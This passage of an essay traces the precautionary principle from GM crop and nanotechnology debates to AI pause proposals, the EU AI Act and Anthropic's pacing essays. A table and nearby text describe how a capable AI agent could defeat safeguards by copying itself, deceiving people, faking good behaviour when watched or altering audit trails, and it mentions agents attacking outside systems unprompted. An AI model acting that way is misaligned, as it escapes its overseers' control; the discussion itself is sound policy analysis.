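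A third option is to wait. In the first row's example, if one year of research would show for certain whether the crop is dangerous, waiting would result in about 20 expected deaths from the pest, compared with 100 for permitting the crop now and 200 for refusing it permanently. If officials could recall the crop, permitting it now would result in only 0.1 expected deaths, and waiting would be a mistake. A moratorium is therefore most useful when the possible error is irreversible and somebody is doing research that will reveal it.

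Sunstein later accepted a rule of this general kind. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he supported special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He wanted regulators to compare the worst case under each option and consider what they would lose by eliminating the most serious one. He also thought it could be worth giving something up to keep options open when a harm is irreversible. By *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he was willing to accept maximin itself in some cases of this kind. His early argument still limits the later rule, because regulators must also consider the catastrophes that precaution might cause.

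### Ruin and GM crops

In 2014 the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and four colleagues, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, argued that GM crops belong among the catastrophic cases. They wanted to limit the precautionary principle to the risk of ruin, meaning harm that is global and irreversible. They excluded modest use of nuclear power because an accident would do only local damage. They thought GM crops could cause ruin because living things spread, ecosystems are connected, and farmers all over the world may plant the same variety.

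Taleb and his colleagues' central argument was that a small chance of ruin becomes a large one if people take it often enough. If each new crop had a 0.1% chance of causing global ruin, the chance that at least one of 1,000 crops did so would be about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). They argued that no benefit could make up for this, since nobody would be left to enjoy it, and compared planting GM crops to relieve hunger to playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They also argued that years without a disaster prove little, because past records give no warning of a rare catastrophe.

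The calculation is correct, but it depends on the 0.1% figure, which the argument gives no way to measure. It also assumes that the risk is the same for each crop. If the risk started at 0.1% and halved with every new crop as breeders learned more, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%.

Biologists objected mainly to the claim that GM crops are a special case. Breeders have long crossed distant relatives and used radiation or chemicals to produce random mutations, which can change far more of a plant's DNA than inserting one known gene. Most crops also survive poorly without farmers. Taleb and his colleagues replied that conventional breeding works gradually and locally, so nature and farmers remove its mistakes before they spread.

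The American maize blight of 1970 is a useful test of that reply. A fungus destroyed about 15% of the national crop because most hybrids shared a trait that made them vulnerable. Taleb's group is right that planting one variety everywhere is dangerous, but these plants were conventionally bred, and breeding had not weeded out the weakness. Seed companies replaced the vulnerable hybrids within a few seasons, so the damage was widespread but not irreversible. The case supports planting genetically varied crops, whatever method breeders use. The ruin argument applies much better to an organism that could spread without farmers planting it and could not be recalled.

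### Precaution as a way of investigating

Other defenders thought critics had misunderstood the principle's purpose. At a Harvard conference in 2000, Ted Schettler of the Science and Environmental Health Network said that it "doesn't tell you what to do" but does tell people what to look at. GMWatch's *The New Uncertainty Principle* (2000) preserves Scientific American's report of the conference.

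Andy Stirling, a British researcher in science policy, developed this view most fully. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016), he wrote that precaution means "steering innovation, not blocking it". He thought conventional risk assessment, which assigns probabilities to a list of outcomes, worked only when people know the probabilities and agree on which outcomes matter. When they don't, he argued, officials should examine the claimed benefits as closely as the alleged risks, find out who paid for the evidence, and compare the technology with its alternatives, including doing nothing.

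For Bt brinjal, an official following Stirling would ask how to protect aubergines from caterpillars and compare the GM plant with current spraying, insect traps and natural predators. This avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes, because the official has to examine the risks of every option and none is automatically forbidden. It also answers Harris and Holm, because the investigation includes small experiments.

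A weakness of Stirling's approach is that it does not specify how long the investigation should last or what to do if it ends without an answer. A government that wanted to delay a crop indefinitely could always ask for one more comparison. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* sets out Stirling's framework, which begins by screening a technology to decide whether it needs ordinary risk assessment, public deliberation or a fuller precautionary appraisal. The paper notes that politics and public perception often decide the outcome anyway.

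The OECD tests the idea by imagining a regulator who must decide whether to approve the first steam engine, with modern knowledge of climate change. A ban would have prevented much of the warming but also the escape from widespread poverty. The OECD suggests that the regulator could run small pilots or allow the engines with regular reviews of their effects. This is sensible advice for a harm that builds up slowly, but reviews would be of little use against one that arrived all at once.

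### How often do warnings prove false?

The case for precaution also depends on how many warnings turn out to be wrong. In its 2001 history of late lessons, the European Environment Agency described hazards, such as asbestos, that governments had recognised too late, and argued from them that some surprises will always escape a risk assessment. Prospect's critical review *Over-precautionary tales* replied that unforeseen effects can also be good, as with aspirin and penicillin, and that avoiding every conceivable harm would rule out almost any action. Because the agency's history collected warnings that came true, it also cannot show how many others proved wrong.

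The agency addressed this in a second volume in 2013, with a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. They found 88 cases in the literature that somebody had called a false alarm. They then checked whether a government had regulated the supposed hazard as a precaution, and whether later evidence showed the regulation was unnecessary. Only four cases passed both tests: American measures against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and preparations for a second maize blight in 1971. In the others, the risk was real, the science was unsettled, no government had regulated the hazard, or the dispute was about a trade-off between two risks.

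The figure of four out of 88, less than 5%, does not measure how often warnings prove false, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of complaints about false alarms, and nobody knows how many warnings that list left out. Their definition also excludes scares that changed what people bought without leading to regulation. The largely mistaken alarm over monarch butterflies would barely count as a false alarm under it, because it led to little more than a temporary buffer.

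The treatment of unsettled cases is a bigger problem. Since nobody can prove a substance completely harmless, a warning can remain unsettled for decades and never count as false. Tickner had also co-edited a book on putting the precautionary principle into practice, so he was not a neutral judge. The chapter still establishes the narrower point that most of the false alarms critics had cited were poor examples.

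More's historical evidence has the opposite bias. He asked whether precaution would have allowed aeroplanes, X-rays and penicillin, which all proved valuable, and left out thalidomide and leaded petrol. To make a fair estimate, researchers would have to collect every serious warning from a given year, before anyone knew the outcome, and follow them all for decades.

Even a reliable rate would not be enough to judge the decisions, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused a paralysing nerve disorder in roughly one in 100,000 of them. Sunstein would point out that this precaution harmed several hundred people. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions, so preparing a vaccine was reasonable given what they knew.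 But they could have stored it until the virus spread, keeping most of the protection and avoiding most of the harm.

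## What early writers on AI risk took from these debates

While critics of the precautionary principle argued about crops and chemicals, some people who had discussed molecular nanotechnology at the Foresight Institute turned to artificial intelligence. They kept Bill Joy's fear of a single irreversible error but rejected most of the remedy he proposed.

### Documented links and resemblances

In spring 2001 the institute posted a notice from Eliezer Yudkowsky titled *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*. He was one of its senior associates and a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit. He had drafted a long paper on how to build a benevolent AI and hoped to discuss it at the members' gathering that weekend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented an early version of a paper on human extinction to senior associates in April 2001, quite possibly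 at the same gathering.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) and Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) both refer to the nanotechnology debate. Yudkowsky argues against Joy, discusses the Foresight Guidelines and prints an endorsement from K. Eric Drexler. Bostrom cites Joy's essay, Robert Freitas's calculations, the Guidelines and Yudkowsky's draft, and thanks Joy, Freitas and Mike Treder for their help. He also cites a handbook on the precautionary principle by Joel Tickner, who later co-wrote the study of false alarms.

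Some later texts also continue the Foresight Institute's own work. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann's *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the institute, discusses decentralised ways to reduce the dangers of computer attacks, nanotechnology and human-level AI. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) treats genetic engineering, nanotechnology and superintelligence as cases of one recurring problem, but that comparison does not show that one debate shaped another.

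### Yudkowsky's case against relinquishment

In 2001, Yudkowsky thought nobody could stop the development of advanced AI, though he much later called for a worldwide halt to it. He separated AI and molecular nanotechnology from cloning and GM food. Opponents of GM food can succeed by keeping it rare, even if farmers elsewhere grow it, whereas opponents of AI would have to prevent anyone from ever developing it.

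He thought Joy's plan assumed a "we" that did not exist. Even if most governments banned AI, computers would keep improving, putting AI within reach of governments that ignored the ban, then of small groups, and eventually of a single hacker. The European halt on GM crops supports his argument, since it kept the crops out of European fields while American farmers planted them. His prediction about a single hacker is less convincing so far, because the strongest AI systems of 2026 come from companies with enormous data centres.

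In a mailing-list message of April 2001, *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky accused Joy of treating all risks of extinction as equally unacceptable. Someone who thinks that way will prefer an option with a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk to one with a definite 20% risk. The first option's total risk is 59.4%, almost three times as high.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on giving relinquishment a 1% chance of success. With the same 60% and 20% figures, relinquishment is safer if that chance is above two-thirds. Yudkowsky gave reasons to think success was very unlikely and to expect secret projects to care less about safety, but he had no way to estimate how much more dangerous those projects would be.

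### Could anyone enforce rules for AI?

Yudkowsky also opposed regulation, arguing that an AI would be harder to inspect than a replicator. An inspector could fairly easily check that a replicator carried encrypted instructions, as the Foresight Guidelines required. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat its current goals as possibly mistaken guesses about what is right, so that it would accept correction. An inspector might find that feature in the design, but could hardly tell whether the programmers had been honest with themselves about their reasons for what they taught the AI.

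He expected legislators to choose rules that sounded absolute, such as an unbreakable command never to harm people, and to reject better designs as loopholes. He preferred informal pressure from other researchers and "selective support", which means trying to speed up the technology you want.

The Singularity Institute made its recommendations to developers in a companion document, the *Guidelines on Friendly AI*. One was that an AI should model the process that created it. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the institute had not rigorously defined words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so an AI's builders could define them to suit themselves.

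Hibbard's main complaint was that the institute ignored politics. Yudkowsky trusted the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to solve the safety problem. Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and that the computers' owners, corporations and governments, would choose the AIs' goals instead of the researchers and build in their own aims of profit and power. He wanted a public agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, as agencies already did for cars and household chemicals.

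Hibbard was right about who would own the strongest systems. He did not solve the problem of verification, but Yudkowsky set the standard too high by asking for a law that would guarantee a friendly AI. No law guarantees a safe car, but a regulator can still require tests and reports and punish companies that conceal a known fault.

### An error that nobody survives

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People have learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by living through many of them. Robert Goodin's objection to trial and error applies most strongly to extinction, because people cannot live through it and learn from it. They have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

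Bostrom's example of acting on incomplete knowledge was the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted it as a risk at the time, because people can act only on what they know. He called this the "core wisdom" of the precautionary principle, but thought that stronger versions, such as those about the burden of proof, could easily become too simplistic, so he accepted a weak version.

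Bostrom did not accept maximin. Every option has the same worst case, because a cosmic accident could cause extinction whatever people do. He joked that, under maximin, everyone should therefore start partying. He proposed maximising the chance of any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Stephen Gardiner's later version of maximin ignores unrealistic outcomes, so it excludes the cosmic accident. It is less helpful when a technology and the attempt to stop it both carry a realistic chance of extinction.

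Bostrom had two objections to broad relinquishment. The first was that a permanent end to technological progress would itself be an existential disaster by his definition, because humanity would never reach its potential. This hardly applies to Joy, who wanted to give up only the most dangerous research. The second, more serious objection was that governments probably could not prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential. There were many independent states, surveillance was limited, and the work might not need rare materials or large factories. A single escaped replicator could be fatal, so an imperfect ban would not offer the protection it does for the ozone layer, where minor violations do little damage.

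Bostrom still supported some forceful restrictions. He imagined that one laboratory had built the first assembler and that others would soon follow because most of the research was public. He wanted a moratorium on dangerous uses, with governments limiting the use of assemblers and monitoring everyone who had one until defences against replicators were in place. If a country refused and persuasion failed, he thought others might have to use force, even before it had attacked anyone. In his essay, Joy proposed intrusive inspections but no pre-emptive attack.

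### Why the order of inventions matters

Bostrom's main alternative to a ban was differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, governments could fund vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs while delaying work on biological weapons. They would also try to develop defences against replicators before many countries could build replicators.

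The proposal is a response to Joy because it holds that people may be able to change when an invention arrives even if they cannot prevent it. It is also a response to optimists who trust progress to supply its own remedies. Companies have too little reason to provide protection from extinction, because it benefits everyone, including people who do not pay for it. Without deliberate effort, a weapon may therefore arrive before the defense against it.

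Yudkowsky and Bostrom both concluded that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, should come before molecular nanotechnology. Such an AI could quickly design defences against replicators, while molecular machines would do little to make AI safe. Bostrom's main exception was that nanotechnology might help people copy human minds into computers, which might be a better route to superintelligence.

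In an invented example, replicators and AI both arrive, ten years apart. Replicators carry a 2% risk of extinction for each year without a defence. AI carries a one-time 10% risk when it arrives and, if all goes well, immediately provides a complete defence against replicators.

| Order | Risk from replicators | Risk from AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | About 18% over ten years | 10% | About 26% |
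| AI first | None, because defences are ready | 10% | 10% |

The total in the first row is 1 − (0.98¹⁰ × 0.9). It is slightly less than the sum of the two risks because people face the danger from AI only if they survive the replicators. Changing the order removes more than half the risk, even though both technologies are still invented.

However, the example assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If developing it ten years earlier left too little time for safety research and raised its risk to 30%, developing AI first would be the more dangerous order. The two orders are equally dangerous when the risk from early AI is about 26%.

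Bostrom wrote that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what". Even if they can't count on avoiding those dangers, preparation might reduce them, so this is not a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky did give a reason to hurry. More powerful computers make it easier to build an AI by brute force, without understanding it, but no easier to give it good goals. If computing became extremely cheap, a project that skipped safety could finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in that situation, but not a hundred. This is a good reason to start safety research early, but it supports building the AI early only if cheaper computers add danger faster than the extra years of research remove it.

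It can also be hard to tell which research to slow. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work. A funder asked to favour harmless research would probably have approved the project. Differential development works better for obviously protective technologies, such as vaccines and masks, than for methods with many uses.

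In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction, and the case for developing AI early depended heavily on that forecast. AI did come before self-replicating nanomachines, though nobody had arranged it. No such machine had been built by 2026, so there was no period of danger from them that faster AI development could have shortened.

### When the machine can work against its safeguards

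The Foresight Guidelines were written for machines that would follow their design or break down. An intelligent agent, which makes plans to reach a goal, might treat a safeguard as an obstacle.

| Safeguard for replicators | What it assumes about the machine | What a capable AI agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | It does not try to outlast the timer | Copy itself, or persuade someone to reset the timer |
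| Artificial "vitamins" | It cannot arrange its own supply | Pay or deceive people to provide what it needs |
| Broadcast control | It waits for genuine instructions | Imitate the sender or take over the transmitter |
| Encrypted blueprint | Its instructions change only by random error | Rewrite its own program deliberately |
| Audit trail | It does not care what the record shows | Alter the record, or behave well while people are watching |

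The replicator safeguards worked better against accidents than against attacks, but an accident with an intelligent agent can involve the same resistance to safeguards as an attack. In Bostrom's example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Nobody intended harm, but the machine would have a reason to defeat any safeguard that slowed the calculation. Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence as a more likely cause of extinction than an accidental release of grey goo.

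Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that they could not restrain an advanced AI by force. Limits that relied on the AI being stupid or misinformed might work for a while and then fail. He wanted the AI to share the purpose of each safeguard.

His "controlled ascent" shows the difference from an expiry date. A self-improving AI would count its improvements. After 50,000 that no programmer had reviewed, it would come to regard further growth as slightly undesirable, stop pursuing it and call the programmers. If growth continued past 51,000 improvements, the AI would suspend itself until they arrived. The programmers could also add a hidden shutdown, but only one that the AI would accept as justified if it later discovered it.

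This safeguard relies on the same goals it is meant to protect, so if the programmers have given the AI the wrong goals, it may have no reason to stop at 50,000. Yudkowsky partly conceded this weakness. He wrote that an AI able to understand fully why it should slow down would probably be safe enough to improve quickly anyway, but he hoped that a less complete design could still accept the request. A timer outside the AI's control does not depend on the AI's goals, so it remains useful for any system that isn't capable enough to get around it.

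Others hoped to use a capable agent as the defence. According to *Friendly artificial intelligence*, an archived Wikipedia article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny", slightly more intelligent than people and equipped for surveillance, to guard against dangers such as nanotechnology and delay other AIs until their makers had solved the safety problem. Joy's objection to Drexler's planetary shield applies equally to a guardian that can make plans.

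### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that entrepreneurs and academics had founded three years earlier, held an invitation-only conference on AI at Asilomar. The speakers included Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The participants produced a set of voluntary principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported.

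The place and the name recalled the 1975 meeting on genetic engineering, which AI safety researchers had already studied. Blue and Hogan cite a 2015 report on the meeting by Katja Grace, subtitled "A case study in risk mitigation". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, published the report.

Five of the Asilomar AI Principles concern research, 13 concern ethics and values, and five concern longer-term issues. Under the first principle, researchers should aim to create beneficial intelligence rather than undirected intelligence. Others call for cooperation between developers, protection of personal data, and widely shared benefits. Under the longer-term principles, people should avoid assuming a limit to what AI will be able to do and should plan for its risks in proportion to their expected impact. These principles also require "strict safety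 and control measures" for AI systems that can rapidly improve or copy themselves.

That last principle brought replication back into the discussion, but the Foresight Guidelines had been more exact. They prohibited the ability to replicate in a natural environment and listed ways to prevent it. The 2017 principles do not specify which measures count as strict or who should check them. They are precautionary in the weak sense, because they treat uncertainty about AI as a reason to prepare but do not require developers to prove anything before continuing.

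### Who should write the rules?

Blue and Hogan argue that the Asilomar model lets the people who develop a technology set the terms of public debate. Outsiders could watch the 2017 talks and read the principles afterwards, but they did not help choose the agenda. Prominent critics of the AI industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent. Blue and Hogan also believe that a focus on superintelligence distracts from harms that AI already causes, including discrimination and loss of privacy.

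The principles only partly support this last complaint, since most of them do not concern superintelligence. Blue and Hogan have a stronger case when they call the principles vague. They point out that an undirected system could still be beneficial and a controlled one harmful. The principle on personal data covers what users generate but not what companies collect about them.

The case for expert-led rules is that experts often see a danger first and can act before a legislature understands it. Biologists did this in the 1970s, at a meeting that led to better laboratory safety. Yudkowsky's fear that politicians would make unworkable rules for AI is also a reason to give experts a large part in writing them. Expert rules can also serve as a first draft for others, and Blue and Hogan accept that the 2017 principles helped set the agenda for later frameworks.

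But the AI researchers, like the Foresight Institute before them, lacked the advantages the biologists had in 1975. Nobody in 2017 knew how to contain a superintelligence, and no funder or regulator enforced the AI principles. Commercial interests were also much stronger than in 1975. Paul Berg, who led the call for the 1970s moratorium, wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should work with the public on rules as early as possible. He warned that once corporate scientists dominated a field, "it will simply be too late".

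Unlike the biologists, the AI researchers wrote their principles while the work continued, and the Future of Life Institute did not ask for a pause until March 2023.

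## Calls to pause AI, and what the comparison with 2000 shows

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Later proposals range from a ban on superintelligence to a six-week delay at one company. Like the older versions of the precautionary principle, each proposal combines a harm, a standard of evidence and a response.

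### Two calls for a halt

More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They feared a flood of propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and eventually the loss of control over civilisation. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not stop on their own.

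This is a strong version of the principle, because developers must produce the evidence and wait if they lack it. Mae-Wan Ho had demanded the same standard of proof from the makers of GM crops. The signatories set a minimum length of six months for the pause but did not say what should happen if the rules were unfinished by then.

No major laboratory stopped. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that even many signatories ignored the call. Musk announced a new AI company that July.

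In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, called for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This is a moratorium, despite the word "prohibition", because the signatories stated what would end it. It also applies a strong version of the precautionary principle, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the system.

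Research could in principle satisfy the condition about scientific consensus, although the signatories did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed. The condition about public support is separate from the question of danger, because the prohibition would continue if scientists showed that a superintelligence was safe but most people still did not want it. People may reasonably claim a say in such a decision, but that is an argument about consent, which uncertainty about harm does not settle.

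Both calls are also hard to apply, because nobody knows exactly what a system will be able to do until it is trained. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits that developers could measure. Developers would agree not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One limit would use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. More capable models generally have lower perplexity.

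This is also a moratorium, with a clearer trigger than the other two. But Larsen and colleagues point out that developers could cheat. A model that never used the letter "Z" would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was, but it could still be extremely capable.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, sorts most systems by their use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. These bans are mostly not precautionary, because they are based on a judgement that the practice is wrong. For "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, the provider must assess and reduce the risks before selling the system. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof, as the developer of a GM crop does, although in most cases the provider checks its own system.

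Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. The law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must test the model, reduce any risks found and report serious incidents, but does not have to prove the model safe or get permission to train it. The Act applies a weak version of the precautionary principle to these models, even though they include the systems that worried the signatories of both calls.

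### Amodei's delay and Burnham's guardrails

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for this in September 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a group of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked outside computer systems without being told to. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

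That point is fair for technical research, but the 2023 signatories also wanted time to set up independent audits and write rules, neither of which required more capable models. Amodei's own first step, giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, is an institutional reform that companies could have begun in 2023.

In November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to the explanation reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted to protect the model's files better and to improve its alignment, meaning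 how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay.

The delay is a weak form of precaution. Anthropic acted without proof that the next model would be dangerous, but it sets the standard itself and decides when it has met it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. It does not measure the benefit of better security, which was one of the delay's main purposes.

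Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay per day of waiting shrinks as the wait gets longer, from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait, so delaying superintelligence by a full year would probably require a wait of about six months or more. Amodei had written in September that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

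The mathematician Olle Häggström wants a complete stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Amodei's offer would slow the car to 85. The comparison is fair if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability that developers will reach anyway, but less fair if they use the extra time to make the next model safer.

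Amodei also wants legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model and let the government block its training or release if the risk was unacceptable. If the evidence was inconclusive, companies could go ahead unless officials stepped in. This is a weak version of the precautionary principle with an added duty to investigate. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable when carelessness causes harm, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Liability can encourage care beforehand, but it is not a precautionary measure, because courts act only after someone has suffered damage.

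On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can oversee AI and intervene, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check the developers' work, and AI serves the public good. Britain will seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

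Burnham relied on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the institute thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but remained "highly uncertain". Acting on such a warning is precautionary in the weak sense of Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Burnham did not propose a halt or say what should happen to a developer who cannot show that a system is controllable.

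| Proposal | Harm | Evidence needed to act | Response | Burden of proof | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Propaganda, job losses, loss of control | Lack of confidence that systems are safe | Pause of at least six months | Developers | Strong |
| 2025 statement | Loss of control, up to extinction | Lack of scientific consensus on safety | Halt until scientists and the public agree | Developers | Strong |
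| AI Act, high-risk uses | Damage to health, safety or rights | The use is on a list | Checks before sale | Providers | Fairly strong |
| AI Act, largest general models | Large-scale harm | Amount of computing used in training | Testing and reporting | Shared | Weak |
| Anthropic's delay | Theft, misuse or loss of control | The company's own judgement | Wait of at least six weeks | Anthropic, by choice | Weak |
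| Amodei's proposed law | The same | Officials find an unacceptable risk | Power to block a model | Companies supply evidence, officials decide | Weak |
| Burnham's guardrails | Loss of control | A plausible but uncertain warning | Negotiation, disclosure and checks | Not settled | Weak |

### Opponents of precaution

Marc Andreessen, an American technology investor, attacked the precautionary principle in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He called it deeply immoral, wrote that it would have prevented virtually all progress since people first used fire, and claimed that its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power. He also argued that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths.

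Andreessen was wrong about the history, since the precautionary principle entered the law through German legislation on air pollution. His remark about fire applies only to a strong version of the principle, with an impossibly high standard of proof. The argument that delay leads to deaths deserves more weight, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, accepts that delay has this effect.

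If advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean 10 million more deaths, or about 0.125% of the world's 8 billion people. By this rough calculation, which counts only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Andreessen would reply that the delay would not reduce that chance at all. In an essay that June, he had dismissed the fear of AI escaping control as unscientific and asked what its testable hypothesis was.

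The economist Bronwyn Howell makes a narrower objection in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. She argues that regulators designed their risk rules for older "big data" systems, which differ fundamentally from large language models. She prefers rules for specific applications to general ones. The maker of a bank's credit-scoring program can list what might go wrong because the program has one purpose, but the maker of a language model cannot foresee everything millions of users will ask it to do.

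Howell is right that sorting AI systems by use works poorly for language models, and the EU had to add separate rules for general-purpose models. But Andy Stirling argued that unforeseeable outcomes are a reason to doubt ordinary risk assessment, and they don't necessarily justify abandoning precaution. Rules for applications would also miss harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. Howell also relies on a proposed AI liability directive that the European Commission abandoned in 2025.

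Maciej Kuziemski, a researcher at the European University Institute, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He argued in the Gulf Times that governments should use the precautionary principle to shift responsibility onto the creators of algorithms, for instance by requiring them to explain how the algorithms reach decisions. Applied literally, that requirement would keep today's language models off the market, since not even their makers can fully explain them.

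A third group of critics wants to prepare society for AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative but expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

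Their position resembles Aaron Wildavsky's preference for general resilience over preventing particular dangers. This approach works well when harm depends on slow decisions by many people, such as hospitals deciding whether to adopt an unreliable program. It works less well when an AI agent can act over the internet without anyone adopting it. Backups and faster security fixes would still be useful under almost any forecast, and governments could pay for them just as easily during a pause.

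### What scholars take from earlier technologies

Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, used GM crops as a warning for AI policy in *Genetically Modified Organisms* (2019). He begins by describing genetic engineering as a technology that promises to extend life and reduce poverty, comes mostly from American companies, and makes some commentators fear a planet-wide catastrophe. Readers could easily take this for a description of AI.

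Grotto compares the politics of the two technologies, and the politics are closely alike, but this is little evidence of whether the dangers are alike. He notes that most scientists considered GM products safe, whereas hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Needless fear of GM crops therefore cannot show that fear of AI is also needless.

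Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley of Arizona State University draw a more hopeful lesson from nanotechnology in The Conversation, where they summarise their commentary for *Nature Nanotechnology*. They argue that nanotechnology prospered because its supporters brought in campaigners, social scientists and other outsiders early, after seeing the public reaction to GM crops. They think AI policy has relied too much on company leaders and technical experts.

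Maynard led some of this work for the American government, so he knows it well but is also judging his own efforts. He and Dudley do not compare nanotechnology with a similar field that lacked public involvement. Nanomaterials may have prospered mainly because most of them did little harm. Consultation also did not produce the evidence regulators needed, because the British government declined to fund the toxicity centre the Royal Society had requested.

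The history of genetic engineering gives better support to public involvement. In June 1976, when the US government announced its rules for recombinant DNA, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing on the experiments at Harvard and MIT. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how a local board then met twice a week, facing a complete ban if it failed. In February 1977 the city adopted rules that were stricter than the federal ones and included laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the stricter rules at least did not drive the industry away.

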